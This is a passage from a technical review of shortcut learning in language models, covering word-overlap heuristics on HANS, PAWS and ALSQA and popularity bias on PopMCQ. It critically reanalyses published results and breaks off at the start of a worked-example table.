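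McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted slightly differently and found 261 exceptions to the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, as evidence against the overlap rule. Because MNLI draws on several genres of text, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspect that any inference dataset written by crowdworkers would have the same shortage of counterexamples.

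### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that supplies the missing exceptions to three rules a model might learn from MNLI. Under each rule, the model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis meets a certain condition.

| Rule and condition | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails | MNLI pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the hypothesis uses only words from the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 2,158 and 261 |
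| Subsequence: it is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." "The lawyer danced." | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent: it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." "The actor slept." | 1,004 and 58 |

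The rules are nested, since a complete clause is also an unbroken run of words, and any such run uses only words from the premise. To test each rule separately, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen made sure the overlap pairs did not fit the subsequence rule and the subsequence pairs did not fit the constituent rule.

For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, thirty in all. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, so half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments. They chose vocabulary that makes nearly any combination plausible, such as "lawyer" and "doctor", since either can visit the other. Otherwise, a model could reject a sentence like "the book read the student" just because it is absurd. For templates that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each required construction.

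HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". If the judge helped the actor, it is unclear whether "the actor helped the judge" is contradicted or just left open, so a model gets credit for answering either "contradiction" or "neutral".

The table shows the results for BERT and for a simpler model that ignores word order, both trained on MNLI. All figures are percentages.

| Test | BERT | Model without word order |
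|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 72 |
| HANS overlap, entailed | 95 | 99 |
| HANS subsequence, entailed | 99 | 100 |
| HANS constituent, entailed | 98 | 97 |
| HANS overlap, not entailed | 16 | 1 |
| HANS subsequence, not entailed | 4 | 2 |
| HANS constituent, not entailed | 16 | 3 |

Splitting the HANS results by label shows that BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything, which is why its average over the six groups is 55%, close to chance. The few non-entailment pairs it got right came mostly from certain templates. It recognized half the time that "unless the senators ran" doesn't mean that the senators ran, but it got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped.

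McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen doubt that BERT lacked the necessary grammar. Other research had found that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which it could hardly do without telling subjects from objects. They conclude that MNLI contained too little evidence that this distinction matters for inference.

### A hundred runs of the same training

Those BERT scores come from one training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the overlap pairs that break the rule ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

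The range was wider still for some templates, such as pairs with subject and object swapped, where the worst model scored 0% and the best 66%. No model scored above 4% on non-entailed passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers".

A developer could not have told from the MNLI scores which of the 100 models relied least on word overlap. McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training on MNLI can lead to many solutions that are about equally good, and that small random differences between runs determine which one a model reaches. The dataset therefore allows models to learn the shortcut but doesn't determine how heavily each one relies on it.

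The spread also undermines many comparisons between training methods. If scores on these pairs have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 17. A useless new method can therefore easily appear to gain 17 points. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 8. Overall HANS scores hide most of the variation because these pairs make up only a sixth of the test, so a rise from 5% to 55% on them adds about 8 points to the total. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI for their 2026 study, it averaged 9.5% on these pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 over three runs.

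### PAWS and ALSQA

PAWS applies the same idea to paraphrases. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) describes how the creators of PAWS produced sentence pairs with high word overlap by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, then checked the pairs by hand. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" use the same words but mean different things. Swapping "study" and "job" in "What should I prefer study or job?" doesn't change the meaning.

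Models in this test learn from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. The best model that Bandel and colleagues tried, the large version of ELECTRA (a language model from 2020), scored 92.5% on QQP. On the part of PAWS made from Quora questions, it recognized 93.7% of the paraphrases but only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases, for an overall accuracy of 56.6%. Unlike HANS, this part of PAWS is unbalanced. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, report 486 non-paraphrases and 191 paraphrases, so always answering "no" would score 72%, higher than ELECTRA's accuracy.

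Bandel and colleagues made ALSQA to test the effect of word overlap between a question and a passage. They started from SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and asked crowdworkers to reword low-overlap questions using more of the passage's words while keeping the meaning the same. The task is to predict whether the passage answers the question. In one example, the passage states that Chrysler stopped making full-sized luxury sedans in 1981. The question "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" shares several words with the passage, but the passage doesn't answer it.

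ALSQA has only 365 questions, a little over half of them answerable. After one pass through the training data, the base version of ELECTRA was right on 90.8% of the answerable questions and 53.7% of the unanswerable ones. The large version was right on 89.5% and 71.4%. Word overlap therefore also has some effect in question answering, though the gap between the two kinds of question is much smaller than the gaps in HANS or PAWS.

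### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues varied model size and the number of passes through the training data to find out what reduces reliance on overlap. They trained each model six times and report the median. The table gives their results for inference, using only the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
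| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

RoBERTa has the same general design as BERT but better pretraining. Its large version nearly solves this part of HANS after six passes, even though MNLI contains few exceptions to learn from. The MNLI scores change little in comparison.

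Bandel and colleagues measure reliance by the gap between the two HANS columns, which makes BERT-base look better than it is. Its gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but much of that drop came from getting worse at recognizing entailments. Its average over both labels rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, so it had stopped following the overlap rule without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa-base did improve, since it kept its accuracy on entailments.

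Larger models and longer training helped less on PAWS. Six passes over the training data raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on non-paraphrases from 19.0% to 23.9%, with 94.8% on paraphrases. The same model had nearly solved the overlap part of HANS but still labeled most non-paraphrase question pairs as paraphrases, so success on one challenge set for a cue doesn't guarantee success on another.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that size helps because larger pretrained models learn better from rare examples. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on 3,000 unseen sentences using perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. The larger versions did 4% to 8% better than the base versions on ordinary sentences and 15% to 33% better on improbable ones. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability led to the larger models' better results on HANS.

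### From fine-tuned classifiers to instruction-following models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA date from 2018 to 2020, and the versions in these experiments have fewer than half a billion parameters. Later generative models are much larger and can do inference from instructions alone. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models, all of them base models without instruction tuning. They did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt but much better with a few, and within each family the larger models scored higher. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in their own pretraining data, so memorized test items are unlikely to explain the scores.

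In a 2024 LREC-COLING paper, Sun, Xiao and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning brings back the overlap shortcut. They compared models with and without instruction tuning on 1,000 HANS pairs, half of them entailments, and reported overall accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two labels. Since the labels are balanced, the accuracy on each label is the overall accuracy plus or minus half the gap.

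| Model | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned LLaMA) | 16 | 49.6 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 29.5 |
| T5-XXL | 0 | 69.5 | None | – | – |
| Flan-T5-XXL (tuned T5) | 0 | 72.6 | 54.8 | 100.0 | 45.2 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 63.0 | None | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 75.4 | 15.9 | 83.3 | 67.5 |

"None" means the model did at least as well on non-entailments as on entailments. Sun, Xiao and colleagues attribute the gaps to instruction tuning or to the reinforcement learning that often follows it. For T5 and LLaMA the evidence supports this, because the tuned version lost more than 20 points on non-entailments. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT. Even a model that guesses at random has no gap, and GPT-3 has none partly because it is often wrong on entailments. ChatGPT's 67.5% on non-entailments may be no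 worse than GPT-3's score.

A larger model shows a similar effect. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. Each prompt contained eight MNLI examples, and the models were tested on 600 HANS pairs. PaLM got 98% of the entailments and 60% of the non-entailments right, while Flan-PaLM got 100% and 39%. Flan-PaLM's average was almost ten points lower, so tuning did more than make the model more likely to answer "yes".

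This readiness to answer "yes" weakens HANS as a test of generative models. Every pair in HANS has full overlap, so a model that answers "yes" too often gets the same pattern of scores whether or not overlap is the reason. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, where two thirds of the pairs are not labeled "entailment", so it can't have had a general preference for that label. For a prompted model, the test should include low-overlap pairs with the same prompt wording and answer options, but neither HANS study of instruction tuning reports such a control.

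### Changing the answer words

Sun, Xiao and colleagues also changed the prompts they gave ChatGPT, but not the HANS sentences. With 32 examples, a prompt that described the task and asked for "yes" or "no" gave 72.7% accuracy, with a gap of 26.7 points between entailments and non-entailments. When they replaced the answers with arbitrary codes, "A4" for entailment and "B6" for non-entailment, accuracy was 74.5% and the gap was only 1 point. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on non-entailments and fell by 11 on entailments.

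They explain this by a three-way association that tuning creates between the inference task, overlapping words and the answer "yes". When the answer is a code such as "A4", the association no longer applies, and the model has to learn the task from the examples. Four examples were too few for this, as accuracy with coded answers was only 44.7%. But a general bias in ChatGPT toward the word "yes" would produce the same result.

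ChatGPT's gap on PAWS was smaller. With four examples in an ordinary prompt, it scored 79.5% on a balanced sample of 300 pairs, with a gap of 21.7 points. This implies an accuracy of about 69% on non-paraphrases, compared with 42% for ELECTRA-large. With 32 examples, ChatGPT's overall accuracy was the same, but the gap shrank to 7 points. PAWS and HANS have since become standard tests for methods that rewrite training data to remove the cue.

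### HANS under prompting

*Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for three chat models prompted without examples.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 65.9 | 52.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4 | 80.1 | 65.1 |

All three models did worse on HANS than on MNLI, although guessing is easier with two labels than with three. The scores aren't split by label, so little can be inferred from them about overlap. A model that always followed the overlap rule would score 50%. Vicuna scored only 38.3%, so it must have missed at least 23% of the entailments, where the rule gives the right answer. Other problems, such as misunderstanding the prompt, must therefore have caused some of its errors. With a few examples, it scored 62.5%.

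GPT-4's score also depends on the prompt. If overlap caused all its errors, a score of 65.1% would mean that the overlap rule decided 70% of its answers. But Mueller and colleagues gave the March 2023 version eight examples in the prompt and measured 97% accuracy on entailments and 64% on non-entailments, an average of 80.5% and a gap of 33 points.

Mueller and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, using examples in the prompt to show the model how to write out its reasoning before answering.

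| Model | Not entailed, direct answer | Not entailed, with reasoning | Entailed, direct answer | Entailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 82 | 2 | 56 | 99 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 91 | 57 | 72 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 70 | 48 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 58 | 97 | 97 |
| PaLM | 60 | 55 | 98 | 99 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 68 | 51 | 94 | 98 |

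Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered accuracy on non-entailments for every model in the table except Flan-PaLM. GPT-3 went from a mild preference for "non-entailment" to answering "entailment" almost every time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought can increase reliance on the HANS rules, though they note that better prompts might have improved the results. The models were imitating a few worked examples, so the result is a poor guide to later reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought and reward for correct answers.

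### Reasoning models and the current frontier

Searches of the preprint literature found no HANS or PAWS scores for reasoning models or for the leading models of 2026. The most recent score found for an instruction-tuned model is 52.3%, reported in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) for Gemma 3 1B with examples in the prompt. Gemma 3 1B is a very small model by current standards.

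*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from its premises. Six models were right more than 95% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. Valid and invalid conclusions in a syllogism both reuse terms from the premises, so counting shared words would help a model little. These models can evidently ignore overlap when the task is plainly logical, but the study doesn't show whether they do so in ordinary text.

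The other study, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), is less reassuring. It asked models questions about sentences with nested clauses. When the events were plausible, a model could guess who did what from general knowledge, but when they were implausible, it had to rely on the grammar. At the fourth level of complexity, on questions of medium difficulty, models without reasoning scored 58.4% on plausible sentences and 50.7% on implausible ones, while reasoning models scored 88.7% and 55.7%. Reasoning helped far more when plausibility pointed to the right answer. On the easy questions at the same level, however, reasoning narrowed the gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 33 points to 16.

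Although plausibility is a different cue from overlap, and nested clauses are hard for people too, the study shows that models that reason at length can still neglect sentence structure when an easier cue is available. Larger models' steady gains on HANS suggest, but do not show, that the best current models would do well on it.

### Unfamiliar sentences as a rival explanation

HANS sentences are short and odd. In some, lawyers thank actors, and others have awkward grammar, as in "The senators paid in the office danced". A model might score low only because the text is unfamiliar.

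People find HANS difficult. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. In an earlier study, crowdworkers scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers' errors were split about evenly, with 75% correct on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, whereas BERT's errors were nearly all on non-entailments.

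Stranger grammar in the non-entailed templates can't explain at least one of BERT's failures, which involves passive sentences. BERT correctly labeled "The tourists supported the authors" as entailed by "The authors were supported by the tourists", but it wrongly labeled "The senators helped the managers" as entailed by "The senators were helped by the managers". The two premises have the same structure and the two hypotheses are equally simple, yet BERT scored 100% on the first template and 0% on the second, as the overlap rule predicts.

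McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, and BERT's score rose to 100% in all six groups. That alone doesn't decide between the explanations, because the new pairs taught BERT about the vocabulary and grammar as well as breaking the cue. The researchers then left some templates out of the added data. In one version, they kept non-entailed passives but removed entailed ones, and BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. Unfamiliarity can't explain the drop, because BERT had now seen far more passives than before. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

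Zhang and Pavlick changed the cue in the training data and kept the test the same. They had Llama-2-7B write about 1.8 million MNLI-style pairs, then selected a training set in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. As they fine-tuned another copy of the model on this set, its accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs dropped toward zero. The oddness of the HANS sentences can't explain the drop, because the sentences didn't change. The model also got worse on most other tests, but general damage would make it guess rather than get nearly every such pair wrong. Training on an unselected sample of the same synthetic data did not consistently lower HANS scores, even though full overlap was about twice as common in it as in MNLI.

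ChatGPT's results with coded answers support the same conclusion. Changing the answer words can't make a sentence less strange, so these results rule out odd text as the source of the gap, though they don't rule out a simple preference for "yes". HANS also rules out remembered facts as an explanation for inference errors, because no model has memorized whether an unnamed lawyer visited a doctor.

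The variation among the 100 BERT runs doesn't favor either explanation. If MNLI has almost no examples like those in HANS, different runs may treat such sentences differently for no particular reason. The runs would also differ if some had adopted the overlap rule more fully than others.

The objection is right that the shortcut matters less in ordinary text, since Joshi and colleagues' models had a far smaller gap between the labels on ordinary high-overlap pairs than on HANS. But overlap still causes errors there. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that a man left his mare, Whitebelly, behind and borrowed Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis is that he borrowed Whitebelly. All 100 of McCoy, Min and Linzen's models got this pair wrong.

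## Famous answers in question answering

Researchers usually measure an answer's popularity by how many views the answer entity's Wikipedia page gets. "Popularity bias" can mean that a model knows more about famous entities than obscure ones, that a dataset contains mostly famous answers, or that a model chooses a famous candidate when a less famous one is right. Only the last is a shortcut, and showing it requires separate evidence.

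### Knowing more about famous things

Researchers usually cite PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, for the gap between what models know about popular and less popular entities. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) credit PopQA with making page views the standard measure of popularity and with showing that models recall facts about popular entities more accurately.

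Some newer models still show this pattern. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted three models to list every fact they could about 600 entities. They measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and recall by the percentage of facts in a reference collection that the model's list covered.

| Model | Recall, under 20 statements | Recall, 20 to 49 | Recall, 50 or more |
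|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The prompt gave 50 to 100 or more as the expected number of facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for others, which may explain part of the rise. Popularity here also refers to the entity in the question rather than the answer. For example, "What was Einstein's sister called?" is about a famous man but has an obscure answer. A model with little information about obscure people will make more mistakes about them, but those mistakes will not necessarily favor famous names.

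### Datasets with famous answers

Sun and colleagues describe the all-celebrity training set only as an illustration, but *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* measures a related case.

*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) finds that when language models write multiple-choice questions, the right answers consistently appear more often in large text collections than the wrong ones. A test-taker who always picked the most common option would probably beat chance on such questions. This could matter for instruction tuning, since models now write much of the data.

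Questions written by people may have the opposite bias. Abdallah and colleagues scored the popularity of the right answers in four question-answering datasets from 0 to 1. Each dataset's median was between 0.09 and 0.17, and at most about 10% of its answers scored above 0.7. But they had already discarded every question for which they couldn't find three wrong candidates more popular than the right answer. This removed many of the most famous answers, so those answers must be more common in the original datasets.

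### The Scottish Parliament example

Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a fine-tuned model seems to take the shortcut. A passage explains that a member of the Scottish Parliament can introduce a member's bill, and that "a private bill can be submitted to Parliament by an outside proposer". When asked who may also submit private bills, Llama 3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning answered "Scottish Parliament's member" instead of "an outside proposer". It gave the same answer when asked who can submit a member's bill, which was correct for that question.

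Sun and colleagues attribute the error to popularity, arguing that a member of parliament is better known than an outside proposer. But both are roles rather than named people, and "outside proposer" has no obvious popularity score. The member may seem "better known" only because members introduce most bills in most parliaments. Other cues could also have produced the error.

| Cue | Answer it favors |
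|---|---|
| Which candidate the passage mentions first | The member |
| Words shared by the question and the answer itself | The member ("Parliament") |
| Words shared by the question and the surrounding clause | The outside proposer ("private", "bill", "submit", "to", "Parliament") |
| General knowledge of who introduces bills | The member |

Word overlap could therefore explain the error only if the model compares the question with the answer. If the model looks for the clause that best matches the question, overlap leads to the right answer. Order of mention explains the error as well as popularity does. The second question doesn't separate these two explanations, because both favor the right answer, the member.

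A more informative edit would put the outside proposer first to test order of mention, and another would replace the two roles with named people of different fame to test popularity. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on rebalanced data answered both questions correctly, but its accuracy across their question-answering tests rose by no more than 0.4 points.

### PopMCQ

Abdallah and colleagues built PopMCQ to test models' preference for famous answers on a large scale. It has 12,210 questions: 9,584 from EntityQuestions, 1,050 from Natural Questions, 874 from MuSiQue and 702 from WebQuestions. Each question has four options and no passage, so a model has to answer from memory.

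For every question, GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers, ranging from well known to obscure. A program looked up each candidate's Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 and converted them to a score between 0 and 1. Within a question, the most viewed candidate is supposed to score 1, and a candidate without a page scores 0. More than 99% of the candidates had a page. As a check, Abdallah and colleagues compared the scores with the probability each model assigns to the names themselves, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70.

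The program kept the question the same and chose its incorrect answer options in six ways. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3-8B on the MuSiQue questions and the average across all 22 models and the four datasets.

| Condition | Wrong options | Llama-3-8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 44.9 | 42.5 |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 45.5 | 43.8 |
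| Gradient | One high, one medium and one low in popularity, all above the right answer | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer | 44.9 | 43.3 |
| None of the above | One very popular and two obscure, with "none of the above" correct | 23.2 | 14.5 |

The 22 open models have 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and include versions of Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek. A model's answer is the letter from A to D that it gives the highest probability.

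Besides accuracy, Abdallah and colleagues use three main measures of popularity bias:

- The correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between whether an answer is right and how popular the chosen option is. A negative value means that the model's wrong choices tend to be more popular than its right ones.
- The high-popularity selection rate is the share of answers that fall on the two most popular of the four options. Guessing gives 50%.
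- The popularity gap is the average popularity of the chosen options minus that of the right answers.

In the trap, the correlation on MuSiQue averages −0.864, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chooses a highly popular wrong answer 66% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that language models systematically favor popular options.

### What the trap builds in

The right answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so even a model that chooses at random picks a more popular option whenever it is wrong. Falcon-7B answered 26.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and Llama-3-8B answered 45.5% correctly. Both models had a correlation of −0.868.

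A simple case shows why. Suppose that a model's right answers are all less popular than its wrong ones, with no ties in popularity. The correlation then depends only on the accuracy a:

ρ = −√(3a(1 − a))

Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.25, which gives a correlation of −0.75. If the wrong answers all tie for the highest score, guessing gives about −0.99. A correlation of −0.87 is therefore no evidence of a preference for famous answers. Abdallah and colleagues note that the correlation barely changes between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models and infer that size doesn't reduce the bias. But the design would keep the correlation strongly negative in both models.

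The same problem affects the finding that models are almost always wrong when they choose a very popular option. In the trap, choices with a popularity above 0.7 were right only 3.5% of the time. Such a choice can be right only if the correct answer has a popularity above 0.7, which is true of about 4% of the MuSiQue questions.

The high-popularity selection rate could be more informative, because it depends on how errors spread over the three wrong options. A model with no preference among them would choose one of the two most popular in two thirds of its errors. On MuSiQue, the share is between 93% and 96%. But it barely differs between Falcon-7B, which is close to guessing (96%), and Llama-3-8B (95%).

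The most likely reason is ties in popularity. The popularity gaps imply that the models' wrong choices scored more than 0.9 on average, so the three most popular candidates must often have had nearly the same score. If all three tie for first, every error counts as choosing a highly popular option, so the rate of such choices equals the error rate.

The gradient condition should avoid ties, because its wrong options must have different scores. In that condition, all of Falcon-7B's errors on MuSiQue went to the two most popular options, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fame seems unlikely to explain so large a difference between two weak models, but the order of the options could. If the program listed the wrong options from most to least popular and randomized only the position of the right one, a model that nearly always answers "A" would appear to favor famous names. Abdallah and colleagues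 state that they randomized positions, but this pattern is hard to explain if they shuffled all four options.

### Accuracy in the trap and in reverse

A preference for famous options should lower accuracy in the trap and raise it in the reverse condition. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% in the baseline, 45.5% in the trap and 44.9% in the reverse condition. On EntityQuestions, which makes up more than three quarters of the benchmark, all 22 models did better in the trap than in the baseline, with Phi-2 rising from 45.5% to 67.9%.

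Abdallah and colleagues explain that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out, because they often have little to do with the question. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the trap and the baseline differ in plausibility as well as popularity, so the easier options could hide a real preference for fame. GPT-4o's ratings of how plausible each wrong answer was correlated only weakly with popularity (about 0.2), but that figure covers all candidates and doesn't show that the trap's options were as plausible as the baseline's.

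In the reverse condition, many right answers are so obscure that GPT-4o's list didn't contain three less popular alternatives, so the program used the baseline question instead. The results suggest that this happened often. If the right answer were always the most popular option, the popularity gap could never be positive, yet it averages +0.026 on MuSiQue. The similar scores in the baseline and reverse conditions therefore come partly from the same questions.

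Abdallah and colleagues also note that 29% of errors in the trap are on questions that the same model gets right in reverse, so the model can't simply have lacked the knowledge. But on MuSiQue, the opposite change was about as common. Models were wrong in the trap and right in reverse on 17.4% of questions. Their average accuracy was 36.9% in the trap and 36.5% in reverse, so they must have been right in the trap and wrong in reverse on about 17.8%. Replacing the famous wrong options therefore changes many answers but doesn't make models more accurate.

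Weak models may produce many of these changes by guessing. Abdallah and colleagues illustrate the bias with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the less popular Marie de' Medici. The model gave its choice a probability of 0.276, compared with 0.25 for an even split over four options.

### One famous name and two obscure ones

The "none of the above" condition is better suited to measuring a preference for famous answers, because one wrong option is much more popular than the other two. Abdallah and colleagues report that models correctly chose "none of the above" 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. That gap reflects both a preference for fame and a reluctance to answer "none of the above". If the models had spread their errors evenly over the three names, they would have chosen each about 30% of the time, so the preference for the most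 popular name is about four percentage points.

The share of errors that go to the famous name also differs between datasets. "None of the above" has a popularity of 0, so the popularity gap in this condition is the average popularity of the chosen options. If the famous name scores 1 and the obscure ones about 0.05, which fits the reported figures, the famous name accounted for about 39% of the average model's errors on MuSiQue but only about 29% on EntityQuestions. An even spread would be 33%.

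MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, and the models have learned fewer of the answers. They may favor a familiar name when they have little other relevant information, and reject it when they have more. This preference is closer to a sensible default than to a shortcut, because the questions come without a passage the models could use instead. The estimates also can't separate fame from plausibility, so even the small preference on MuSiQue may have another cause.

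### Questions the models could already answer

Abdallah and colleagues tested whether models choose famous options even when they know the correct answer. They first asked five models the MuSiQue questions without any options, then looked at each model's trap results for the questions it had answered correctly.

| Model | Right without options | Right in the trap, on those questions |
|---|---|---|
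| Phi-4 | 45.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.2 | 33.5 |

It makes sense to test the models on questions they have already answered correctly, because a model that knows the answer has no need to guess by fame. The models made surprisingly many errors, but without their accuracy on the same questions with random wrong options, we can't tell how many of the errors were due to fame. Gemma-2-9B chose the right letter on only a third of the questions that it had just answered correctly, so it may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. Abdallah and colleagues emphasize that 99.8% of the errors went to a more popular option, but the trap guarantees this because its wrong options are more popular than the correct one.

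Errors on these questions look differently distributed from those in the whole set. Llama-3-8B chose one of the two most popular options in about 71% of its errors, close to the two thirds expected without a preference. But only about 24 of its errors on all 874 questions fell outside the two most popular options, while about 39 did on the 336 it had answered without options. The 874 questions include those 336, so the figures contradict each other, possibly because the two analyses handled ties differently.

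PopMCQ contains the material for a better test. A researcher could take questions that a model can answer without options and replace one wrong option with a more famous candidate that has the same plausibility rating. To measure how many of the changed answers are due to fame, the researcher would randomize the order of the options and compare the results with those from a replacement as obscure as the original option.

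### Stronger models

Abdallah and colleagues also tested five stronger models on the MuSiQue questions: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B. Three of the five are less accurate in the trap, a pattern the open models don't show.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Trap accuracy | Trap errors | Trap answers counted as highly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
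| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 41.3 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 52.1 |
| o1-mini | 70.1 | 64.5 | 35.5 | 44.8 |

In the reverse condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.6%, slightly above their baselines. With 874 questions, the drops of six or seven points in the trap condition are larger than chance would normally produce. These models have also learned more of the answers, so their errors are less likely to be guesses. Taken at face value, this is the study's best evidence that models are more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is famous.

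However, the last two columns are inconsistent. The right answer in the trap is the least popular of the four, so any highly popular answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't have chosen a highly popular option on 50.5% of the questions while making errors on only 41.3%. Its correlation of −0.61 is also weaker than the trap should produce at this accuracy. Both discrepancies would arise if the right answer was sometimes among the popular options in these runs, in which case the trap differed from the one the open models faced. The drop in accuracy may still be real, but confirming it would require repeating the test with corrected figures.

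Newer models have now superseded all five. Giordano and Razniewski were already testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, though they did not test for a preference among options. Most of the 22 open models are even older, and none exceeds 32 billion parameters.

PopMCQ also doesn't show whether instruction tuning causes a preference for fame. Many of the open models are base models without such tuning, and the study doesn't vary what any model was tuned on. The closest comparison is between Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a chat model tuned from Mistral. On MuSiQue, both did better in the trap than in the baseline, Mistral by 1.9 points and Zephyr by 4.0, so there is no sign that tuning made Zephyr more vulnerable.

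### How PopDebias works

Abdallah and colleagues first tried to reduce the errors with prompts. Warning four models that popular options may be wrong changed their accuracy in the trap by between −4.2 and +2.8 points. A prompt to think through each option had about as small an effect. If fame caused many of the errors, a warning might have helped more, although small models often fail to follow such instructions.

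They then developed PopDebias, which changes the model's probabilities after it has read the question. It gives each option i a weight that falls with its popularity:

wᵢ = 1 − b × popularityᵢ / highest popularity in the question

The strength of the correction, b, is the same for all four options. Their worked example has four options, of which C is right.

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Reweighted probability | Final probability |
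|---|---|---|---|---|---|
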